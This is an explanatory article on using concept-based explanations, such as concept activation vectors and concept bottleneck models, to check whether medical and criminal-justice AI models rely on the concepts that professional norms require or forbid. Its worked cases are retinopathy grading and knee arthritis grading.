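# Concept-based explanations as a test of human values in medical and criminal justice AI

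## What a concept-based check is and what it is meant to show

A concept-based explanation describes the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) model in terms of properties that people name and reason with. Such a property might be a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) in a photograph of the retina, or a prior conviction in a bail decision. Researchers have proposed concept-based checks, which compare these explanations with the standards that bind doctors and courts to find out whether a model reaches its answers for reasons those standards accept. Accuracy figures cannot replace this check, because a model can be right for a bad reason. For example, a chest X-ray model that has learned to recognise the portable scanner used for the sickest patients will score well at first, but its accuracy will fall when the hospital replaces that scanner.

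### Concepts and norms

The literature uses the word "concept" loosely. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier definition of a concept as "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object, or even an idea". It sorts concepts into attributes that people define in advance, clusters of similar samples that a network forms during training, prototypes (typical training examples or parts of them), and phrases from a written description of a class. A check against a human standard depends mainly on the attributes defined in advance, because rules use words that people already have. A cluster that a network forms may strongly affect its output, but someone has to name the cluster before any rule can apply to it.

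A norm is a professional, legal or moral standard that sets which concepts a decision must, may or must not rest on. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) separates norms from values, which are abstract goals such as equality, and from morals, which are judgements of right and wrong. A norm is narrower because it is an expectation about conduct in a particular role. Human values enter a concept-based check through norms, because an auditor can search a network for race but not for fairness. The norm of equal treatment forbids certain uses of race.

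The table gives the usual standing of some common concepts in the two sectors.

| Sector | Concept | Standing | Ground, and what is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Diagnostic signs (microaneurysm, bone spur, low ferritin) | Required | Clinical grading and diagnosis rest on them |
| Medicine | Age | Permitted, contested | Many diseases grow likelier with age; its use in rationing care is in dispute |
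| Medicine | Race | Contested | Some clinicians treat it as a marker of risk, others as a crude stand-in for ancestry, poverty or discrimination |
| Medicine | Scanner marks, borders, logos | Forbidden | They carry no information about the patient's body |
| Criminal justice | Current charge | Required | The law ties detention and sentence to the alleged or proven offence |
| Criminal justice | Criminal record | Permitted, contested | Convictions are an accepted ground; arrests also reflect where police patrol |
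| Criminal justice | Age | Permitted, contested | Youth predicts reoffending but also lessens blame |
| Criminal justice | Neighbourhood | Contested | It may show ties to a community, and it can stand in for race and income |
| Criminal justice | Race | Forbidden, partly contested | Equal treatment rules it out as a ground; some would allow it for correcting bias |
| Criminal justice | Appearance | Forbidden, partly contested | A face is no evidence of risk; the weight of demeanour in court is in dispute |

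A concept's standing can differ between jurisdictions and specialties. The table's entries for neighbourhood and appearance are interpretations of general principles of equal treatment, not of rules written for prediction software. Scanner marks are the easiest case. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) lists borders, text marks, logos and camera-specific patterns among the shortcuts that image models pick up. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not a sound reason for the decision. In criminal justice, Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) notes that most models for predicting reoffending depend explicitly on age and criminal history but not explicitly on race. Such models appear to respect the table, but whether they do depends on how much information about race they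 take in through the permitted concepts.

### Why heatmaps do not settle questions about reasons

The most common explanations of image models are heatmaps, also called saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its importance to the output. Poeta and colleagues distinguish where in an image a network finds its evidence from what it detects there. Heatmaps show only the first, while norms concern the second. A bright patch at the edge of a knee X-ray could reflect a bone spur, which a radiologist must consider, or a metal marker that a technician put on the film, which should be ignored. Heatmaps also can't identify concepts that have no particular location, such as a patient's age, which may slightly alter the whole of a retinal photograph.

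People also read heatmaps badly. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom of each picture. In one data set the word always matched the picture, and in others a random word replaced it at a set rate. To learn roughly how much each network relied on the captions, they tested it on pictures without them, where a network that had learned from the captions would lose accuracy. Fifty people then looked at heatmaps of two of these networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right. The study was small and its captions were artificial, but under medical norms a model should ignore a stray word in the corner of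 an image, and viewers could not tell from the heatmaps whether a network had done so.

Kim and colleagues proposed testing for concepts directly, using concept activation vectors. A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input) that separates examples of a concept from other examples.

### Encoding and reliance

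A model encodes a concept if the concept can be read from its activations. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to predict whether the concept is present. A model relies on a concept if changing or removing the concept changes the output. A model can encode a concept without relying on it, and much of the difficulty of concept-based checks comes from confusing the two. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concept Alignment* that similarities between human and machine representations "do not guarantee" that a model uses human concepts in a human way.

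A probe can detect a concept that a model's output does not depend on. Take a toy model with two activations, *a* and *b*, whose output *y* equals *a*. Let *c* be a forbidden concept, with *c* = 1 for people who have the property and *c* = −1 for people who do not, and let *b* = *c*. Suppose at first that *a* is unrelated to *c*. A probe that reads the sign of *b* recovers *c* without error, but changing *b* does not change the output. The output's gradient is (1, 0) and the concept lies along the direction (0, 1), so their dot product is 0. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a more direct test, which holds a concept at a constant value and records the average change in the output. Here, holding *b* at 0 for everyone leaves every output unchanged. An auditor who used only the probe would wrongly conclude that the model relies on the forbidden concept.

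Now suppose *a* correlates with *b*, with *a* = 0.6*c* + 0.8*e*, where *e* is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, unrelated to *c*. The correlation between *a* and *b* is then 0.6. The rule *y* = *a* is the same as before, and holding *b* constant still changes nothing. But people with the property now get an average output of 0.6, and people without it get −0.6. *a* now also contains information about the concept. If the noise is normally distributed and the two groups are equally large, someone who sees only *a* can guess *c* correctly about 77% of the time, so deleting *b* would not delete the concept from the model.

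The correlation also distorts the measurement of reliance. A simple way to find a concept's direction is to subtract the average activations of people without the property from the average of people with it. When *a* and *c* were unrelated, this gave (0, 2), which points along *b*. With the correlation, it gives (1.2, 2), which leans toward *a*. The output rises along that direction by about 0.51 per unit of distance for every input, so the test result indicates reliance on the forbidden concept even though *b* never affects the output. Directions found by training a classifier can lean in the same way when *b* is noisy.

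Whether the report is wrong depends on what it means to change the concept. If *c* and *a* correlate only because they share a cause, changing *c* leaves *a* alone, and the report is a false alarm. But *c* may bring about part of *a*. Suppose *c* is race, *a* is a count of past arrests, and the local police stop one group more often. Changing *c* from −1 to 1 at its source would then raise the output by 1.2, with *b* still playing no part. The arrest count has become a proxy, a permitted variable that stands in for a forbidden one. The model satisfies a norm that only bars race from the formula, but it violates a norm against unequal treatment by any route.

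### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what influenced the model. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes plausibility metrics, which rate whether an explanation looks coherent and reasonable, and benchmarks that compare explanations with a field's established concepts, such as the scores doctors use to assess organ failure. A good result on such a benchmark shows that experts can follow the explanation, but not whether the model works as the explanation describes. Mollapour and colleagues describe a dangerous case in which an explanation names a clinically meaningful concept while an artefact drives the prediction.

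An unfaithful explanation can also lead people to accuse a program wrongly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* gives an example from criminal justice. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a simple linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that an approximation can reproduce a program's outputs while computing them from different things. The same can happen with the toy model. Someone who could see *b* and *y* but not *a* would fit the line *y* = 0.6*b*, which would summarise the outputs fairly well but misdescribe how the model computes them.

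### The check as an argument

Set out in full, a concept-based check is an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. A norm requires, permits or forbids certain concepts, and these are the concepts on the list.
2. The auditor has found each of these concepts in the model.
3. The auditor has measured how far the output relies on each.
4. The measured reliance agrees, or disagrees, with the norm.
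5. Therefore the model follows, or does not follow, the norm.

Drawing up the list assumes that someone has stated the norm, and often nobody has. Dönmez and Falenska read 281 papers on making language technology socially acceptable and found that many left the normative basis unspecified; "underspecified" was the label annotators used most often for what a paper was trying to align. Written standards can also be faulty. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024) had four medical experts compare MIMIC-III, a widely used set of hospital records, with the World Health Organization (WHO) disease hierarchy. The experts found diseases that the data set did not classify by WHO standards, as well as known faults in the hierarchy itself, some of which the WHO has since addressed. A model that departs from the written standard may therefore occasionally be right where the standard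 is wrong.

The list must also be complete, which is harder to ensure. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) notes that people "might fail to choose the right concepts to query". In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) measure how complete a list is with a completeness score. The score is the best accuracy achievable from the listed concepts alone, minus the accuracy of random guessing, divided by the full model's accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means that the list accounts for the model's accuracy, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Their extreme example is a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its independent yes-or-no inputs are "yes". The score is 1 when the list includes every input but drops to 0 if even one is missing. Real models are seldom so brittle, but the example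 shows that a long list is not necessarily close to complete.

A missing concept can distort the ones that are present. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict named concepts first and then compute their answers from those concepts (concept bottleneck models). One task was detecting sarcasm and another was telling gulls from terns in photographs. When they left a relevant third concept off the list, the relation the model learned between the other two conflicted more with features that a separate network had extracted without labels. The effect was modest, with a p-value of 0.0488, and neither task comes from medicine or law. Even so, when an auditor gets an odd reading for a listed concept, the cause may be a fault in the list.

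An auditor who looks for a concept in a model has to assume that the examples used to define it are good. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, note that these methods take their concepts from a separate labelled data set, and list the choice of that data set among the factors users overlook. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) raises a medical version of the problem. If the examples of a diagnostic sign come mostly from patients of one population, the resulting direction may be less meaningful for patients whose bodies differ from those in the examples, so the check would be weakest for the people it is often meant to protect. Even with good examples, the classifier may learn something other than what the doctor had in mind, an objection that *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*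 (2020) raises in connection with health records. The Alan Turing Institute's short guide, *Concept Activation Vectors*, adds that the method assumes the concept lies along a straight line in the activations and that the auditor has picked a suitable layer of the network, since results vary from layer to layer.

Measuring reliance assumes that the auditor can change one concept without changing the others, which the toy model shows is hard when concepts are correlated. It also assumes that the measurement reflects reliance and not something else. Yeh and colleagues concede that scores from concept activation vectors show only whether a concept is related to a prediction, so the most important concept may go undiscovered while several minor ones pass the test. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026) found that earlier measures of faithfulness failed a basic test,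 which was to score an explanation built from random concepts worse than one built from real ones.

Comparing the result with the norm is difficult because norms rarely come with quantities. The rule that an eye doctor must consider microaneurysms does not specify how much a model's output should change when one appears. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), which is about healthcare, addresses this with a score for whether the features behind a prediction match what clinicians expect, such as haemoglobin and ferritin for iron deficiency. The score combines how well the important features are identified with whether experts approve of them, so a low value could mean either that the explanation is bad or that the model is unsound. Averages can also hide violations of a norm. If a forbidden concept raises the score of half the defendants and lowers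 that of the other half by the same amount, its average effect is zero even though it improperly changed every defendant's score.

Reliable evidence that a model relies on a forbidden concept is enough to show a breach, but finding no such reliance shows compliance only if the list of concepts was complete, the instruments were sensitive enough, and the test cases resembled those the model will meet in use. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey of explainable AI in medicine, reports that clinicians want to see which features a model used so that they can verify whether these were appropriate, but cautions that explanations "cannot guarantee that model desiderata are satisfied". Concept-based checks cannot test some norms at all, such as a defendant's right to be heard, because it concerns the procedure a court follows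 rather than the concepts a model uses.

### Where the proposal comes from

People wanted to use explanations as an ethical test before concept-based methods existed. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton used the prediction of reoffending as an example and asked how anyone could be sure that "predictions do not discriminate on the basis of race". A model's accuracy gave little assurance of this, so demands for fairness led to demands for interpretable models.

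In a 2018 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim and colleagues turned this into a method for neural networks. They wrote that "interpretability is also important to ensure that ML [machine learning] models reflect our values". They list this as one of several motives and do not develop it into a procedure, though their experiments come close to one. They tested two popular image classifiers for sensitivity to gender and race, which the classifiers had not been trained to label, and found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron". They also compared a model for grading eye disease with the signs that doctors use. In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), Kim said the programme is limited because people may hold a value that machines have no vocabulary to express.

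Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) generalize that worry in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, arguing that people and machines must share concepts before they can share values. They use a formal model of an observer who infers what a person wants from what the person does. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery only through a building that she does not know is unlocked, so she buys her coffee at the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the restaurant. Rane and colleagues prove a bound on how large the loss from such a mistake can be, and the bound grows with the mismatch between the real town and Alice's understanding of it.

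They then simulated the situation in small mazes. A program that inferred only preferences was confident but wrong in the difficult case. A program that also inferred the person's understanding of the maze got it right, and the judgements of 100 human participants resembled those of this second program. Mazes with two goals are much simpler than court cases, and in them the machine misreads a person, Alice, whereas an auditor has to read the machine. The argument still applies to the meaning of words. In their 2024 paper, Rane and colleagues cite a classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow in the background, and a norm about wolves would have no meaning in such a system. Sharing a concept is only a precondition for following a norm, since a model can represent race accurately and use it exactly where the law forbids.

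The clearest proposal for this check in healthcare comes from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. One use listed in its guide is "Auditing a medical imaging model to verify it focuses on diagnostic features", such as tumour characteristics, rather than on irrelevant concepts such as scanner type or the patient's position. This gives both a norm (the required and forbidden concepts) and a method. The guide reports no audit of this kind. *Concept-based Model Explanations for Electronic Health Records* extended concept activation vectors from image models to networks that predict adverse outcomes from a patient's history, so more types of medical model could be tested.

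Examples this explicit are hard to find for criminal justice. The Turing Institute's example of a fairness test is about hiring. Parisini and colleagues call human-level interpretability "critical for high-consequence domains such as medicine, scientific discovery and criminal justice", but do not propose a comparison with legal norms. *Unbiasing on the Fly* (2024) works through scenarios in both medicine and criminal justice, including hospital readmission and the prediction of reoffending, in which a human overseer corrects biased decisions. Its explanations are counterfactual, meaning that they show which changes to a person's data would have changed the decision. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, argues that "transparency is paramount" where constitutional rights are at stake, but does not discuss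 concepts. The reason for the lack of examples may be partly technical, since most programs that predict reoffending use tables of named variables, such as age and number of convictions. These inputs are already concepts, so an auditor does not need to extract them from a network's activations, but still has the harder task of working out what they stand in for.

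## Diabetic retinopathy grading tested against eye doctors' signs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is common and can lead to blindness. Doctors screen for it by examining photographs of the retina, but there are too few specialists to examine everyone with diabetes, so researchers have trained neural networks to grade the photographs. Eye doctors grade the disease by a published list of visible signs. The norm therefore already consists of concepts, which makes the disease suitable for a concept-based check.

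The first visible sign is usually a microaneurysm, which looks like a small red dot. Other signs are haemorrhages (bleeds inside the retina), hard exudates (yellow deposits of fat leaked from damaged vessels) and soft exudates, or cotton wool spots (pale patches that have lost their blood supply). Intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA), which are widened or new capillaries within the retina, appear in more advanced disease. In the last stage, abnormal new vessels grow on the retina or the optic disc. The 2003 international scale has five grades.

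| Grade | Name | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No retinopathy | None |
| 1 | Mild | Microaneurysms only |
| 2 | Moderate | More than microaneurysms, but less than grade 3 |
| 3 | Severe | Many haemorrhages in all four quarters of the retina, veins of irregular width in two or more, or IRMA in one or more |
| 4 | Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding from them |

Kim and colleagues also count laser scars among the diagnostic concepts. Doctors treat advanced retinopathy by burning small spots across the retina, and the scars remain visible. A network that relies on them partly repeats an earlier doctor's diagnosis. A human grader may do the same, but the scars don't help with untreated patients, who are the main reason for screening.

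### How the test works

To test for microaneurysms using testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), an auditor collects one set of photographs that contain microaneurysms and another set that do not, runs both through the trained network and records the activations at one layer. The auditor then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector *v* has length 1, is at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary and points to the side with microaneurysms.

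The next step is to find out how the network's output for a grade changes when the activations move slightly along *v*. Let *f*(*x*) be the activations for a photograph *x*, and let *h* be the rest of the network, which turns activations into an output for that grade. The sensitivity of the output to the concept is the directional derivative

*S*(*x*) = lim(ε→0) [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

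The gradient ∇*h* contains the rate at which the output rises with each activation, and its dot product with *v* gives the rate along the concept's direction. The auditor computes *S*(*x*) for every photograph of the grade and counts how often it is positive:

TCAV score = (number of photographs of the grade with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of photographs of the grade)

If 150 of 200 grade 4 photographs have a positive derivative, the score is 150/200 = 0.75. A score near 1 means the concept pushes almost every photograph toward the grade, a score near 0 means it pushes almost none toward it, and a score of 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

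The TCAV score is the fraction of derivatives that are positive, so it ignores their size. Suppose the 150 positive derivatives are 0.001 each and the 50 negative ones are −1 each. The score is still 0.75, but the average derivative is about −0.25, so on balance the concept counts strongly against the grade. In the toy model described earlier, a correlation of 0.6 gave a derivative of about 0.51 for every input, so the TCAV score would be 1. With a correlation of 0.01, the derivative would be only about 0.01, but the score would still be 1. Kim and colleagues noted that another measure could take size into account, but the count became the standard one.

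Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector, so the method includes a significance test. The auditor keeps the positive examples and repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random negative examples each time. A two-sided t-test compares the mean score with 0.5. A concept that passes has a consistent effect, but the effect may be small. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across 500 runs, the standard error of their mean is about 0.0045, so a mean of 0.52 passes easily.

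The test also doesn't rule out chance patterns in the positive examples, because every run uses the same ones. Suppose that *a* has no correlation with the concept in the toy model, but the 45 positive examples happen to have an average *a* one standard error above its true value. About 84% of fresh negative sets of 45 will then give a direction that leans toward *a*. The score will be 1 in those runs and 0 in the others, so the mean will be about 0.84 and will pass the test even though the concept has nothing to do with the output.

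Different random examples can change the result. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that the variance of the vector is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples, but the score may not stabilize in the same way. When a derivative is close to zero, a tiny change in the vector can flip its sign, which changes a full vote in the score.

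Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the yes-or-no vote with a graded one. Each photograph contributes Φ(*S*/τ), where τ is the standard deviation of *S* due to uncertainty about the vector and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A derivative of zero contributes 0.5, and one equal to τ contributes 0.84. Under their assumptions, the contribution is the probability that the true derivative is positive. They also advise using all the examples to train a single vector instead of dividing them among many. Their method makes borderline scores more stable, but in this form it doesn't measure the size of an effect, because τ shrinks as the auditor adds examples and even a very weak effect eventually scores close to 1. An auditor who wants to know how much a sign changes the grade has to report the derivatives, or alter the sign in the photograph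 and observe the grade.

### The 2018 results

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on the four networks they had trained with captioned pictures, where they roughly knew the answer. They made one vector from the pictures and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. All four networks recognised taxis well without captions and had high scores for the picture concept. For cucumbers, both accuracy on uncaptioned pictures and the score for the picture concept rose as the captions in training became less reliable.

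The 50 people who judged two of these networks from heatmaps did little better than chance. Whenever one of the two kinds of heatmap conveyed the right answer, the other did not. The participants never saw TCAV scores, so the study is evidence against heatmaps but does not show that people read concept scores any better. Captions and pictures are also easier to tell apart than the signs of an eye disease, which often occur together.

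Kim and colleagues then tested a network that graded retinopathy from 0 to 4, and discussed the results with one doctor. At grade 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors associate with that grade and low for a concept with no diagnostic value. At grade 1, the score was high for microaneurysms, as the scale would suggest. It was also fairly high for HMA, which in eye medicine usually means haemorrhages and microaneurysms counted together. HMA was more common at grade 2, and the network often graded mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance at grade 1.

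The finding does not show that HMA caused the over-grading. A positive derivative for grade 1 means that more HMA raises the grade 1 output, but the network over-grades an eye when the grade 2 output is higher. HMA would explain the mistake only if it raised the grade 2 output by more than the grade 1 output, and a count of positive derivatives for grade 1 cannot show that. Taken literally, the doctor's correction might even increase over-grading, because if HMA raised the grade 1 output less and everything else stayed the same, grade 2 would have the higher output more often. The result was still a useful lead because it pointed to a particular sign at a particular grade.

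### A second test on public photographs

In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) tested all six signs described above, from microaneurysms to new vessels. They trained a network on more than 33,800 photographs from four public collections. It graded 81.2% of the test photographs correctly, but most of the test photographs showed healthy eyes. When each grade counted equally, accuracy was 62.3%.

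For each sign, the researchers picked 45 photographs with it and 45 without it, balancing the other signs between the two groups, and repeated the procedure with 20 different sets of photographs without the sign. They took activations from the last block of layers before the prediction and computed scores on 50 test photographs of each grade. They accepted results with p < 0.05, so about one of the 24 combinations of six signs and four disease grades would pass by chance even if no sign had any effect.

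| Grade | Signs that scored highest | Comparison with the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microaneurysms | Agrees |
| 2 | IRMA, soft exudates, microaneurysms | IRMA belongs mainly to grade 3 |
| 3 | Microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard and soft exudates, IRMA | Agrees |
| 4 | New vessels, then hard exudates and haemorrhages | Agrees |

Storås and Sundgaard went back to the data because the score for IRMA was surprising, and found that several photographs labelled grade 2 contained IRMA. The network had also assigned several grade 3 photographs to grade 2. It may therefore have learned how the human graders applied the scale, including where they did not follow its wording.

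The agreement at grade 4 is less impressive than it looks. New vessels define grade 4, so nearly all the photographs used as examples of new vessels should also be examples of grade 4. A network that grades well will have separated grade 4 from the other grades in its last layers before the prediction, whatever evidence it used. The vector for new vessels is therefore likely to point toward grade 4 even if the network recognised those eyes by their laser scars. Balancing the other five signs reduces this problem but cannot remove it. Storås and Sundgaard also had few examples to work with. Only 49 photographs in the collections had new vessels marked on them, and they used 45.

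Storås and Sundgaard also trained a concept bottleneck model on the six signs. Only one collection had all six signs marked, so the model had much less training data. It was right on 55.0% of test photographs from that collection, compared with 66.7% for the ordinary network, and on only 24.8% of the combined test set. Concept activation vectors don't limit the training data in this way because they need sign labels only for the examples used to define each sign. Storås and Sundgaard compared both methods with published guidelines and left feedback from eye doctors for later work.

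*Developing Explainable Machine Learning Model using Augmented Concept Activation Vector*, another paper from 2024, comes closer to testing reliance because it changes the sign itself. It describes adding bleeding patterns to photographs of healthy eyes and measuring how the activations in the second-to-last layer changed. They shifted only slightly toward the average for diabetic eyes, which the paper attributes to the small number of patterns added. A shift in activations does not show that the diagnosis would change.

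### Weaknesses of concept vectors

An auditor who names a vector "haemorrhage" assumes that it stands for haemorrhages and nothing else, and that it would mean the same in any layer. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested these assumptions in *Explaining Explainability*. They proved that vectors in two layers can have the same effect for every input only if the function connecting the layers is the sum of a linear part and a part that repeats exactly along the concept's direction, which is unlikely in a trained network. They also measured agreement between layers, with a score of 1 when every layer puts a concept on the same side of a random baseline and 0 when the layers split evenly. In a network trained on everyday photographs, the average score was 0.868, but 14% of scores were 0.5 or lower, which means at least a quarter of the layers put the concept on the opposite side from the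 rest. Storås and Sundgaard tested a single layer, so their rankings might differ in other layers.

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) offers a remedy that merges the vectors from all layers into one. In one network, the standard deviation across layers of the score for "dotted" in pictures of zebras fell from 0.218 to 0.019. Because the training directly penalises differences between layers, this drop shows that the training worked but does not show whether the new scores are more accurate. In the same network, the average score for "zigzagged" fell from 0.647 to 0.503, which changes a positive influence to almost none, and no correct value is known to check this against.

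Concepts that occur together are hard to separate. Nicolson and colleagues made artificial pictures of coloured shapes in which only triangles were ever red, and trained a network to recognise classes that included striped triangles. Redness scored high for that class, but the network correctly identified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on redness, and the high score came from the overlap between the vectors for "red" and "triangle". The signs of retinopathy overlap at least as much. In one of the collections that Storås and Sundgaard used, all 81 photographs with marked signs contain microaneurysms and hard exudates, and 80 contain haemorrhages. The high score for HMA at grade 1 in 2018 could partly reflect microaneurysms, which are expected at that grade. Kim and colleagues tried to limit such overlap by using examples of the other concepts as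 the negative set, which makes a vector relative to those concepts.

A vector can also encode where a concept appears in an image. When Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors on pictures with stripes only on the left, the vectors responded mainly to the left side of the image. Position matters medically in a retinal photograph because exudates near the centre of vision can require referral when the same exudates further out would not. Nicolson and colleagues recommend mapping which parts of the image contribute to a vector, training vectors at several layers, and checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities.

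The choice of negative examples mattered as much as any of this. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and made vectors for the features that dermatologists look for. With random negative examples, the classifiers behind the vectors were right only 50 to 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Using photographs that lacked the feature raised accuracy to 60 to 75%, but vectors with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other vector. The researchers concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores, even though irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect.

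Collecting examples by hand also limits how many concepts an auditor can test, although *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes how a vision-language model can label the examples automatically. Mollapour and colleagues checked concept explanations by altering regions of a retinal photograph and recording how the response for each concept changed. They compared a segmentation model, which outlines structures in the image, with a vision-language model. The segmentation model located concepts better, but the vision-language model was more faithful for blood vessels, so reliability depended on both the concept and the method. Their audit covers the tools that detect concepts and does not test whether a grading network relies on those concepts.

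### What agreement with a doctor establishes

The melanoma experiment shows that faulty vectors can produce scores that an expert would approve, so agreement with a doctor's signs is weak evidence that a network bases its grades on those signs. It is still some evidence, because a network that used neither the signs nor anything correlated with them would be unlikely to match the scale at several grades. But agreement cannot distinguish a network that detects new vessels from one that detects something that accompanies them, and it gives no information about untested concepts, such as the patient's age. The disagreements were more informative in both studies, because each led to something that could be checked: the confusion between grades 1 and 2, and the IRMA in photographs labelled grade 2.

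A doctor's approval may also depend on familiarity. In the doctoral thesis *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024), sonographers estimated fetal age with help from a model that explained its estimates. When the explanations did not match how the sonographers made decisions, they could reduce trust and performance. If the same holds for eye doctors, they will tend to accept an explanation that repeats their own reasoning, whether or not it is faithful to the model.

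One doctor's view of the signs also reflects only one version of the grading standard. Rovai and Rovai (2026), in *One Scale, Four Texts*, translated four published grading texts into exact rules: the English screening definitions, an Italian guideline, and the 2003 and 2017 versions of the international scale. A patient whose eye has microaneurysms and a cotton wool spot returns for routine screening under the English rules but goes to a specialist under the 2017 international rules. The 2017 text is also unclear about whether any IRMA or only prominent IRMA counts toward the severe grade, so some of the grade 2 photographs with IRMA that puzzled Storås and Sundgaard may have had the right label under one reading.

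Rovai and Rovai applied the rules to photographs with marked signs. In one collection, the English and 2017 international rules disagreed about referral for 26.8% of the 570 eyes on which both gave a definite answer. They then used 310 photographs to train a separate network on the decisions from each set of rules. The network trained on the English decisions agreed with 92.3% of them but only 79.7% of the international ones. A network could fail a check against one set of rules because it had correctly learned another, so an auditor needs to specify which rules the check uses as well as which signs.

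These comparisons assumed that the retina was not swollen, which a single colour photograph cannot show. When Rovai and Rovai dropped that assumption, every disagreement involving the English rules became undecidable, because the English decision on those eyes depends on whether the centre of the retina is swollen. A network given only the photograph therefore cannot fully follow the English rules for such eyes, however closely its concepts match a doctor's.

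## Knee arthritis grading through a layer of clinical concepts

The retinopathy studies mostly looked for doctors' signs in networks that had learned to grade without them. Concept bottleneck models instead predict concepts first and compute their answers only from those predictions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested this design on X-rays of knees with osteoarthritis, a disease in which cartilage wears away and the bone around the joint changes. Radiologists grade it from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale by looking for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones, so the norm already consists of concepts, as it does for retinopathy.

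### How the model works

The model has two parts. For an X-ray *x*, a network *g* outputs one number for each concept, and a smaller network *f* turns those numbers into a grade:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), *y* = *f*(*ĉ*) = *f*(*g*(*x*))

Each X-ray used in training comes with a radiologist's values for the concepts and a grade. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent:** *g* learns to predict the radiologist's concept values from the X-ray, and *f* separately learns to predict the grade from the radiologist's values. *f* receives the output of *g* only when the model is in use.
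- **Sequential:** *g* learns first, in the same way, and *f* then learns to predict the grade from the output of *g*.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together by minimising (error in the grade) + λ × (error in the concepts). With λ near 0 the result is an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it approaches the sequential model.

In this design, *f* never receives the X-ray, so everything that affects the grade has to pass through a few numbers with clinical names. An auditor does not have to search for the concepts and can measure reliance on one by editing its number and recording the new grade. Two premises of a concept-based check, that the auditor has found the concepts and has measured reliance on them, therefore appear to hold by construction. But the model reasons in clinicians' terms only to the extent that the numbers represent the concepts they are named after. The only link between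 the number called "bone spur" and actual bone spurs is that *g* made few errors on that concept in training.

### The 2020 experiment

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have the disease or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations of single knees from 4,172 people and set aside the knees of 1,295 people for testing. Radiologists had assessed 18 signs, but the researchers dropped eight, including cysts, because they were absent from at least 95% of the training data. The remaining ten were bone spurs at four sites, hardened bone at the same four sites, and narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the joint. They also merged the two lowest grades, which left a scale from 0 to 3.

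Error here is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded grades. It was 0.441 for an ordinary network, 0.435 for the independent model, and 0.418 for both the sequential and joint models. The layer of concepts therefore did not reduce accuracy on this task, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Using probes to read the concepts from the ordinary network was less accurate. The best probe had an average concept error of 0.68 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 for the sequential and independent models.

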